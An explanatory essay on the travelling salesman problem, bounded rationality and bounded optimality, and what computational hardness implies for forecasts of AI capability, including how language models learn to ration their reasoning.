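# Near-optimal but not exact: what the limits of bounded agents imply for forecasts of AI capability

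## Exact answers, near-optimal answers and forecasts of AI ability

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. It is the standard example of a task where finding a good answer takes very little computation, but finding the best one can take more than anyone has. This difference matters for predicting what AI will be able to do because every AI system, like every person, has limited time and computing resources, and on many tasks will have to settle for less than the best answer. People disagree about how much worse its answers will be and whether that matters.

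The obvious method is to measure every possible route and keep the shortest. Once the starting city is fixed, the other n − 1 cities can be visited in (n − 1)! orders, which is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Each route has the same length in either direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 routes to measure. Ten cities give 181,440 routes, which a laptop can measure in a moment. Thirty cities give about 4.4 × 10³⁰. In *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman*, Cook (2017) considers running this search on Roadrunner, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2009, with the generous assumption that it could measure a whole route in one arithmetic operation. At that rate, thirty cities would take close to 100 million years, and adding three more would make the search take 29,760 times as long.

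The traveller can instead always go to the nearest city not yet visited. For thirty cities, this nearest-neighbour rule takes 435 look-ups in a table of distances, few enough to do by hand. Johnson and McGeoch (1995), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, report that on random maps its routes average about 25% longer than a lower bound on the shortest possible length. On a mid-1990s processor, the rule took two minutes for a million cities.

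### What makes a problem hard

A problem with a huge number of candidate answers is not necessarily hard. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* points out that there are immense numbers of ways to fly between two remote airports, yet a fast procedure finds a sequence of flights within a budget without trying them all. The travelling salesman problem can also be solved without measuring every route. Cook describes an exact method from 1962 whose running time grows as n²2ⁿ, which for thirty cities comes to about a trillion steps, a routine amount for a modern computer. But exponential running times quickly become impractical as n grows. At a billion steps a second and n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 40 trillion years.

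Computer scientists therefore classify problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves fast, meaning in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's size (n², n³ and so on). Sorting a column of numbers is in P. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked fast, in the same sense. For example, you can check whether a given tour is under 100 miles by adding up its legs. A problem is NP-hard if a fast exact method for it would give fast exact methods for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard.

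Whether any NP-hard problem has a fast exact method is the P versus NP question, which is still open. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, and any claim that NP-hard problems have no fast exact method depends on that belief.

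3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three switches. It is NP-hard, and a standard conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms fast enough to refute this conjecture. The algorithms are still too slow to put 3-SAT in P, so P versus NP remains open.

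NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. Average-case performance is measured on inputs from a stated distribution, and it can be very different. For a million cities, the nearest-neighbour rule is guaranteed only to find a route at most about ten and a half times as long as the shortest, and even this assumes that a detour is never shorter than the direct leg. On random maps of a million cities, its routes averaged 23% above the lower bound. Such a result applies to real problems only to the extent that real inputs resemble the test inputs. Johnson and McGeoch also report results for tables of independent random distances, which do not correspond to any map. For 10,000 cities, the rule's routes were 360% above the bound on these tables, compared with 24% on random maps.

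### How far from the best

An algorithm's approximation ratio is the guaranteed worst-case ratio between the value it finds and the best possible value. For an algorithm A on tours of n cities it is

r(n) = the maximum of A(I) / OPT(I) over all inputs I with n cities,

where A(I) is the length of the tour that A returns and OPT(I) is the length of the shortest one. An algorithm that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 has a ratio of 3/2, again provided that detours are never shorter: its tour is never more than 50% too long. On random maps it averages about 10% over the lower bound. That sort of mismatch is common enough that *The Traveling Salesman Problem and Its Variations* describes most estimates of the ratio as giving only a vague picture of an algorithm's quality.

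The optimality gap is a different measure, which is how far one particular solution is from the best possible, usually as a percentage. We can work out the largest the gap could be without knowing the best solution, by using a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. Cook's example is a tour through 1,904,711 cities, towns and villages, nearly every settlement in the world, which the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found in 2010. The tour is 7,515,790 km long and the computed lower bound is 7,512,218 km, so the tour is at most 0.0476% longer than the shortest possible one.

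A route known to be at most slightly longer than the shortest may in fact be the shortest. In March 2003 Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and by June other researchers had a lower bound within 0.01% of its length. Raising the bound the rest of the way took until May 2004, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine. This proved that the route found fourteen months earlier was already the shortest, so anyone who needed only the route could have used it without waiting for the proof.

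### Agents that cannot optimise

The idea that rational agents settle for good answers because they cannot find the best ones comes from Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the "economic man" of traditional economics as having ample knowledge of his situation, stable preferences, and enough skill in computation to work out which option ranks highest. Simon's doubts about this model went back to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5, where two city agencies ran the playgrounds together and kept quarrelling over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook remedy was to balance the marginal returns of the two activities. Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that the agencies couldn't do this because nobody had any way to measure those returns.

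Simon used "bounded rationality" to mean choice under limited knowledge and computation, and he called the mechanism "satisficing". The agent forms an aspiration about how good an option it should expect to find, then searches and takes the first option that meets it. The aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

One might object that this is ordinary optimisation with the cost of searching included: keep looking until another look costs more than it can be expected to gain. Simon knew the argument well, having worked out a version of it himself for a person selling a house. His reply was that estimating the gain from further search can be harder than the decision the agent started with, so the reformulation hands a second impossible calculation to an agent that could not do the first. (The later theory of bounded optimality has its own answer, which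 is to ask for the best program that a given machine can run.)

Simon argued in *From substantive to procedural rationality* that for problems like the travelling salesman, one of his examples, a theory of rationality has to be about efficient procedures for finding good solutions. Expert chess players work this way too. They seldom consider as many as 100 branches before choosing a move, and they stop when they find one that is good enough. Simon also wrote that computing the optimal tour was infeasible for problems of any size, on computers "present and prospective". That turned out to be too pessimistic, since by 2006 Cook and colleagues had found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest.

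The broader idea has held up much better. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes today's AI agents as systems that pursue goals with limited resources, and draws on bounded rationality for the theory.

### Limits in a forecast

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, how well and by when. Claims about limits mostly bear on "how well". Suppose a parcel carrier's routes are 4% longer than the shortest possible. Then no AI system, however capable, can save more than 4% of the distance by reordering the stops, and a forecaster who extends a trend of yearly savings past that point has made an error of arithmetic. (The system might still do better by changing the task, for instance by moving the depot.)

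The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest route through 33 American locations. Some people wrote in to say that the problem was impossible. Cook quotes the researcher John Little and coauthors, who called these people "perhaps a little over-educated". Several contestants found the shortest route but could not prove it was the shortest, and the contest did not ask for a proof.

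Part of the confusion is that "limit" has several meanings. One is a theorem that no procedure of a certain kind can do a certain task within a given amount of computation. Anthropic proved a major theorem of this kind in November 2026, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n grid of numbers. No circuit of addition and multiplication gates can compute it unless the number of gates grows faster than every fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the result as an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Future AI systems will not get around the theorem, but they may not need to, since it applies only to exact values computed by this kind of circuit and doesn't cover approximate values or less restricted kinds of computation.

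A limit can also come from missing information. Simon describes experiments in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Always guessing X is right 70% of the time, and if the sequence is random, no strategy does better. That 70% is the task's ceiling, the best performance any agent could reach with the information available. More computation wouldn't raise it, but seeing inside the device that generates the symbols would. Most people look for patterns instead of always guessing X. They guess X about 70% of the time and are right 58% of the time. The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists, who always guessed X. The headroom on this task, meaning the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, is therefore zero, although most people fall 12 points short.

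It is also easy to mistake slowing returns to effort for a ceiling. In Johnson and McGeoch's results for random maps of 100,000 cities, the nearest-neighbour rule took 6 seconds and came within 24% of the lower bound. A rule that starts with a separate round trip to each city and merges the trips took 31 seconds and came within 12%. Christofides's algorithm took more than six hours and came within 10%. Returns slowed within this family of methods, but methods that start from a finished tour and keep improving it by exchanging a few links typically get within 3–4%, and a refined version gets within 1–2%. A forecaster with only the first three results might well have concluded, wrongly, that 10% was about the best achievable.

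### When a near miss is worth something

A delivery route that is 1% too long wastes about 1% of the fuel. Route planning is therefore a graded task, meaning that a near miss keeps most of the value. Other tasks are all-or-nothing, such as decrypting a file, where a key with one wrong digit doesn't work. The same mathematical problem can be either kind, depending on how answers are rewarded. Procter & Gamble's contest made route-finding all-or-nothing, because a route one mile longer than a rival's lost the $10,000. An optimality gap of 0.05% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the answer is for.

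Three views of what these limits mean for AI need testing. The first is that computational hardness limits what any AI system can do, however advanced, and that forecasts of unbounded ability don't account for this. The second is that this limit is unimportant because near-optimal answers are good enough for nearly everything people care about. The third is that people already perform close to the best possible level at many tasks, so even a perfect system would not beat them by much.

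The views differ on four questions. How close to the optimum can an efficient algorithm be guaranteed to get? How close do solvers get on problems that arise in practice? How much does extra computation improve a near-optimal answer, and when does that improvement matter? How much room for improvement is left above the best human performance?

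## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

To say how far an AI system falls short of the best possible, we need a standard of "best" that a real machine could meet. The usual standard in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This standard ignores how long the choice takes, but a chess computer loses if its clock runs out while it is still searching for the best move.

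In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that rationality should also account for the resources used in thinking. He called the usual standard type I rationality and defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1987 Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, used the term "bounded optimality" for a system that picks whichever of its reasoning methods gives the most value after accounting for losses from delay. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined the term precisely. A program is bounded optimal if it does at least as well as any other program on the same machine in the same environment.

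### From perfect rationality to bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian compare bounded optimality with three other standards, and chess illustrates the differences. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, given what it has observed. No real chess program can do this, because working out the best move takes time. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the move that was best when it started thinking. Searching every line of play to the end would achieve this, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

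A program with metalevel rationality, which Good called type II rationality, chooses its computations as well as its moves. For each move, it examines whichever positions lead to the best choice it could make within the time limit. This standard accounts for the time spent thinking about chess but not the time spent on metareasoning, which is deciding what to compute next and when to stop and act. Simon's objection to optimal search applies here too, since metareasoning can be harder than the original problem.

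A bounded-optimal program may waste time on some moves and blunder on others, as long as no other program that fits on the same computer would score better on average against the opponents it will meet. It can manage its time by crude rules of thumb if programs with cleverer rules do worse overall.

### The definition

Let M be a machine, l a program that can run on it, and E an environment, together with a statement of how much each outcome is worth. V(l, M, E) is the value of everything that happens when M runs l in E. The bounded-optimal program is then

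l_opt = the program l, out of all those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E).

If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, V is an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. The formula doesn't need a separate term for computation time, because the environment keeps changing while the program computes and V is the value of the events that result. For example, a chess program that computes for too long loses on time and gets a low V.

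A best program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one of those that do has the best average result under tournament rules. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that the point of bounded optimality was to define intelligence in a way that was certain to have a solution.

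The definition helps forecasting because it splits the gap between an AI system's answer and the best possible answer into a part that better software could remove and a part that would take a faster machine or more time. Suppose a route planner's tours are 5% longer than the shortest possible, and the best program for its computer would produce tours 2% too long in the same few seconds. Then better software can remove at most three of the five percentage points. A benchmark score shows only the 5%. For large AI systems, nobody knows how well the best program for the same hardware would do, so the score alone doesn't show how much progress could come without new hardware.

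### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian worked out the bounded-optimal program for a machine that sorts letters into bins by postcode. Letters arrive at irregular intervals. When the next letter arrives, the machine must immediately sort the current one using its best reading of the postcode, or put it in a reject bin if there is no reading yet. The machine has a set of procedures for reading postcodes, each with a fixed running time and a fixed quality (its chance of reading the postcode correctly). A program is a list of procedures to run in order.

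The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes before it. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting c times its running time. If the deadline is random, running several procedures in turn, starting with a quick and crude one, can work better than running only one.

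For example, suppose that three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives a reading of quality 0.2 if the letter arrives between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 if it arrives later, for an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second procedure alone also has an expected quality of 0.25. No program does better, so the most accurate procedure contributes nothing to the best program.

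Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of postcodes correctly. The bounded-optimal sequence and the best single network both did best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence got about 7% more value from the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular. The gain comes purely from arranging the same components better, though the figures depend on the assumed accuracy curve.

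The sequence of networks is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it can be stopped at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. Its performance profile is the quality of the answer it would give if interrupted at time t. For the program that runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, the profile is zero for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 until 7 seconds, and 0.5 from then on. Methods that start with a finished tour and keep improving it are also anytime algorithms, since they always have a complete tour to return. Horvitz complained in 1987 that theorists of computation had focused almost entirely on how long an algorithm takes to finish, as if an unfinished computation were worthless.

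### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is very hard to prove for anything much more complicated than the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined asymptotic bounded optimality, the weaker property of matching the best program if given a machine faster by some constant factor. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets in any environment of complexity n, where n might be the number of cities on a tour. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

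V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

where kM is the machine M made k times faster. (A parallel version gives it k times the memory.)

This resembles "big-O" notation for running times. An algorithm runs in O(n²) time if, for large enough n, it takes no more than some constant times n² steps. The constant could be 2 or 200. Ignoring it lets people prove results that hold on any ordinary computer, without counting machine instructions. The two ideas coincide when only a correct answer has any value and that value falls as time passes. In that case, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when its worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the fastest possible.

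The weaker property makes it possible to build one program for every kind of deadline. The program runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. None of the three mail procedures finishes within 1 second, so it runs the 2-second procedure twice, for the 2- and 4-second deadlines, and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, these runs finish after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. After 2.75 seconds it has a reading of quality 0.7, whereas the best program for random deadlines on the original machine takes 7 seconds to reach 0.5. A machine four times as fast is always enough. Because the deadlines double, the first one that is long enough is less than twice as long as necessary, and all the shorter attempts together take less time than that, so the total is less than four times the time needed.

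A result of this kind is more useful the smaller k is. A program that needed a machine a billion times faster would still satisfy the definition, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program unless k were enormous. For a forecaster, k is the hardware speedup the program needs, which may take a few years or never come.

### When to stop thinking

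An agent running an anytime algorithm has to decide when to stop. The standard tool for this is the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, describe as the expected benefit of a computation minus its cost. If b is what the agent believes now and b′ is what it will believe after the computation c, then

VOC(c, b) = E[value of the best action given b′] − (value of the best action given b) − cost(c),

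where E is the average over the possible results of the computation. The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value, and act when none has a positive value.

Suppose an agent can choose option A, which is certainly worth 0.6, or option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Without further thought, it should take A. A computation that reveals B's value would let it take B when B is worth 1 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The computation is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.2. If A were certainly worth 1, the same computation would be worth nothing, because it could not change the choice.

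An agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop too early. If finding out B's value takes two computations, and neither is useful alone, the formula above gives each a negative value, even when the two together cost less than 0.2. The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this by counting the improvement from a computation and the best ones that could follow it, minus the cost of them all. That is the right quantity, but it is much harder to calculate.

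Horvitz's example was a control system in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether to start a costly treatment for a patient with breathing trouble. It runs a simulation to estimate the probability that the patient has the condition it treats. A longer simulation gives a more precise estimate, but the patient gets worse in the meantime, so the net value of running it rises to a peak and then falls. Horvitz compared the simulation with a cruder method whose estimate improves quickly at first and slowly later. The simulation is better for a stable patient, but if the patient's oxygen suddenly drops, the cruder method becomes the better choice.

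Horvitz drew his curves by hand to show the idea. A formula makes it possible to calculate the stopping time. Suppose the quality of an answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/τ), the same type of curve as in the mail simulation, where a larger τ means slower improvement. If each second costs c, the net value is

N(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ) − ct.

One more second adds about (1/τ)e^(−t/τ) to the quality and costs c. The agent should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

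t* = τ ln(1/(cτ)).

The quality at that moment is 1 − cτ. With c = 0.01, results for three machines are:

| Machine | τ (seconds) | Best stopping time (seconds) | Quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10 times faster | 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100 times faster | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The agent on the original machine is right to stop with an answer 10% short of the best, because another 23 seconds would raise the quality by only 0.09, from 0.90 to 0.99, and add a time penalty of 0.23. The remaining gap is always cτ, so it depends on the penalty per second as much as on the speed of the machine. If that penalty were a tenth as large, the agent would think for 46 seconds on the same machine and reach 0.99. A forecaster who sees a system stop at 0.90 therefore can't conclude that 0.90 is the best it can do.

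The faster machines do more computing in less time. The one that is ten times as fast does twice as much computing as the original in a fifth of the time. The first tenfold speed-up raises the net value by 0.27, and the second raises it by only 0.05 because little is left to gain.

This depends on the shape of the curve. On an all-or-nothing task, such as searching for the key to an encrypted file, quality stays at zero until the search succeeds and then jumps to one. The agent can't use a gradual slowing of improvement to decide when to stop, so it has to weigh the chance of success against the computing time the whole remaining search would take.

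### Objections

An agent that accounts for the effort of thinking seems to face an infinite regress. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes the economist John Conlisk's version. Instead of solving a problem P, the agent should solve a larger problem F(P) that includes the effort of thinking about P. But thinking about F(P) also takes effort, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on. Horvitz saw the same difficulty and said that designers would have to limit the effort using experience or a rule of thumb.

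Bounded optimality avoids the regress by moving the optimisation from the agent to its designer, who looks for the best program once. The agent then just runs that program. Any metareasoning the program does takes machine time like other computation, and V already includes the consequences. I think this answers the regress inside the agent, but Das points out that the designer still has to be rational.

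A program is also the best only relative to a set of expected problems, which someone has to choose. If the designer's beliefs about those problems are badly wrong, the "best" program may do poorly in practice. Das replies that designers should judge a program on the problems it would meet if deployed, and test it on problems as realistic as possible. This makes the standard usable, though it doesn't help much with environments that nobody can predict.

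Das notes that a general-purpose agent has to share its resources among many kinds of tasks, so it can be bounded-optimal over the whole range without being bounded-optimal for any single task. If a specialised program beats a general one at chess on the same computer, that is therefore no evidence that the general program is poorly designed.

The most serious difficulty is that finding the best program is usually intractable, and so is proving that a given program is the best. Even for the mail sorter, finding the exact best sequence can take an exponential number of look-ups in the worst case when the random deadline can follow any distribution. However, fast approximation methods can get as close to the best as the designer likes.

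Das's answer is to use the best known program. If one program does better than another on the same machine and the same problems, designers should prefer it, and they can make that comparison without knowing the optimum. Russell and Subramanian also proved that, in their setting, small errors in building a program have a limited effect on its quality. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is off by at most δ, the finished program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. With both errors at 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.03. No comparable guarantee exists for large neural networks in open-ended environments, so bounded optimality can help compare them, but nobody can confirm that one has reached it.

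### Related theories

Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, applies the same idea to people. The researcher works out which mental strategy would be best given the brain's limits, then checks whether people use it. A person could do nearly as well as a brain can and still fall far short of the best possible performance on the task, so evidence that people think efficiently doesn't show that there is little room to outperform them.

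The brain's limits are not obvious, however. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, ask why a brain with billions of neurons working in parallel can't follow two conversations at once. They suggest that using the same circuits for several purposes makes learning faster but causes interference when two tasks need those circuits at the same time. They also argue that practice changes the limits, so what an agent chooses to do now partly determines its later limits. The original definition, with its fixed machine M, leaves this out.

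Two theories from mathematics and computer science define optimality by a broader condition than the limits of a particular machine. Vanessa Kosoy's optimal polynomial-time estimators are fast algorithms for estimating a quantity that is too hard to compute exactly. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time algorithm has a noticeably smaller average squared error on inputs from a stated distribution. The theory of bounded inductive rationality, by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, describes an agent facing a long series of decisions. The agent considers hypotheses that each specify an option and a predicted reward. It must keep testing those that predict more than it expects to get, and it can reject them only if the rewards fall short. The agent needn't know all the logical consequences of its beliefs. But the theory's guarantee applies to the long run and implies little about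 performance by any given date.

### Language models that learn how long to think

Today's language models face the stopping problem whenever they reason in writing before answering. Each token, a word or piece of a word, adds to their inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer. Extra tokens help more on some tasks than on others. Foster points out that AI agents also have to ration money, risk and human attention.

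De Sabbata and colleagues trained models with a reward based on the value of computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes this reward as the amount a chain of reasoning raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty γ for each token. If γ is 0.001, a chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9 earns a positive reward only if it uses fewer than about 588 tokens. For a chain that raises it from 0.9 to 0.99, the limit is about 95 tokens. The trained models wrote longer chains for harder problems.

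Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to choose how long to think. Its first token selects one of three modes: answer almost at once, reason briefly or reason at length. In training, a correct answer in the quickest mode earned up to 1.3 points, but the reward shrank with every token. A correct answer in the brief mode started at 1.2 points and shrank more slowly, while a correct answer in the long mode always earned 1. For correct answers, the quickest mode therefore gave the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, and the brief mode did from there to about 3,000.

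On 500 competition mathematics problems, the trained model used an average of 2,811 tokens, 41% fewer than the original model's 4,796. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 79.6% to 78.2%. Answers in the two shorter modes were more accurate than those in the long mode, which suggests that the model used the short modes for easy problems. A model can learn to vary how much it reasons only if some problems visibly need less reasoning. An earlier attempt with two modes failed on a number puzzle whose instances were all about equally hard, because the model settled on one mode for all of them.

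Real deadlines are often unknown in advance, as they were for the mail sorter. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with randomly drawn thinking budgets. When the budget runs out, the training procedure cuts off the reasoning and has the model answer from what it has so far. At every budget tested, this model did better than one trained by a standard method. The random budgets can't explain the whole gain, because a version trained only on the full budget also beat the standard method throughout. Qi and colleagues credit other changes to the training for that part of the gain.

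Rationing computation across several problems seems to be harder. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a point value beside each question and one token budget for the whole exam. A bounded-optimal program would favour questions that offer many points for few tokens. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens towards the end. A question's point value had almost no effect on how many tokens they spent on it. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped with the best-value ones no more than a random selection would have.

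In those exams, the models used almost a third of their tokens on questions that the same model also got wrong when given up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. On the 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower, by 5 points on average, than when they got each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly but didn't shift it towards the more valuable questions. Five of the seven were older open-weight models and the other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

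Training seems to help with this too. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to skip problems not worth attempting. The models' scores improved under tight shared budgets.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) provides evidence from stronger models. It gave three frontier models a separate process that decided what to compute next. This improved results in every matched comparison on four benchmarks at the main budget settings, and results often kept improving at larger budgets where those under the models' own control had levelled off. Some of the gain came from using more of the budget, but the same budget was available to the models without the added process. Their usual way of using it was therefore not bounded-optimal, and better software alone could improve their results.

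## The view that computational hardness limits every AI

Better software can bring an AI system closer to the best its hardware allows. But on some problems, even the best program on the fastest computer anyone could build would run out of time before finding the exact answer. Raye gives the core of the argument in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*: "If P≠NP, that holds for every possible reasoner." Several writers conclude that people expect too much of superhuman AI.

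### The argument step by step

1. Planning, scheduling, design and simulation contain NP-hard problems.
2. Unless P = NP, the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem exactly grows, in the worst case, faster than any fixed power of its size.
3. This is a fact about the problem, so it applies to every solver, however intelligent.
4. Therefore, forecasts that AI will be vastly better than people at these tasks are too high.

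The LessWrong post *Many common problems are NP hard and why that matters for AI* (2025) supports the first step with everyday examples. Finding a time when a dozen busy people can meet is a scheduling problem. Choosing what to pack under an airline's weight limit is the knapsack problem, with 2ⁿ possible selections from n items. Dividing a large program into modules is a form of graph partitioning, which means cutting a network into parts with few links between them.

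These examples show that NP-hard problems are common, but particular cases can still be easy. With fifty items, there are about 10¹⁵ possible ways to pack a suitcase. But if the limit is 23 kg and every weight is a whole number of 100-gram units, a computer can find the best selection by filling in a table with one row per item and one column per unit of weight. The table has 50 × 230 = 11,500 entries, and filling it in takes only a moment. It becomes too large to fill in only when the weights have very many digits.

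The second step depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. Part of the evidence comes from many problems in different fields that the University of Illinois' *Intractable problems* calls NP-complete. A fast exact method for any one of them would give a fast exact method for all of them, and nobody has found one. Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97%, lowered it to 95% when AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the November theorem about the permanent.

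The third step is correct, but it is easy to confuse the difficulty of a problem with the cost of the best method anyone knows. Intelligence can't change the first, but it can reduce the second. The 1962 method for the travelling salesman problem brought thirty cities within reach of an ordinary computer, and the problem remained NP-hard. AI systems now find better methods too. Aaronson describes a November 2026 paper by Sanjeev Khanna and colleagues on finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, which settled a question that had been open for decades, and they credit AI with its main ideas. (That problem was already in P, and the improvement on the previous best method is tiny.)

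### Why faster hardware helps so little

Suppose the running time of an exact method doubles with each item added to the problem, as it does for a program that tries every possible selection of items. Ten more items multiply the running time by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. The table shows the largest problem that faster machines could solve in the time the original machine takes to solve one with 50 items.

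| Cost grows as | Original machine | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50,000 | 50 million |
| n² | 50 | 1,581 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | about 60 | about 70 |
| n! | 50 | 51 | 53 |

The same arithmetic applies when comparing a person with a computer. A person who checks one selection per second can try every selection from 11 items in an hour. A computer that checks a billion per second can do the same for 41 items, so a billionfold increase in speed adds only 30 items. The LessWrong post similarly argues that reasoning models give better answers with more inference compute, but each further improvement requires multiplying the spending, and users can double their spending only a limited number of times.

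Raye describes a similar limit on prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so the precision needed for a reliable forecast grows exponentially with its length. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times finer would extend the forecast by about 20 days. Faster computers would not remove this limit, because it comes from a lack of information.

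The benefit of faster hardware depends on how steeply running time grows with the size of the problem. If each new element increased the running time by 10% instead of doubling it, a thousandfold speed-up would allow about 72 more elements instead of ten. A programmer who replaced a 2ⁿ method with a 1.1ⁿ method could go from 50 elements to about 360 on the original machine, a far larger gain than a millionfold speed-up would give with the old method. Calculations based on hardware alone are therefore a poor guide to the capabilities of a system that can invent better methods.

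### Whether building a smarter AI is itself a hard problem

Some forecasts of very capable AI rely on a feedback loop in which an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a still more intelligent one in less time, and so on. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam argues that each step of this loop will probably be harder than the last, and he uses computational chemistry as a comparison. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since that field began in the 1950s, but exact simulation of more than a few electrons is still infeasible. Even the fastest approximate methods require computation that grows with the square of the system's size.

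Naam then supposes that the difficulty of designing an AI also grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and no AI in the series would ever be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

A simple model gives these figures. Let the team's intelligence be 1, and let an AI of intelligence x take x² units of work to design. The team built an AI of intelligence 2, so it did 4 units of work. If an AI of intelligence x can do 4x units, the intelligence x′ of its successor is given by

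(x′)² = 4x, so x′ = 2√x.

Starting from 2, this gives 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. (The original version of Naam's post, which Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes, said that the second AI would be only 70% as intelligent as the first. That figure results if the team did 1 unit of work, but then it could not have built the first AI.)

In a follow-up post, Naam wrote that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly prevents a runaway. This holds in the model, but the ceiling can be very high. If the work grows as xᵖ, intelligence levels off at 2^(p/(p−1)) times the team's, which is 2.8 times for p = 3, 4 times for p = 2 and 2,048 times for p = 1.1. Nobody has measured p, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence for measuring it. Soon after Naam's posts, Hertling (2014) made a similar complaint in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, comparing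 the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known probabilities.

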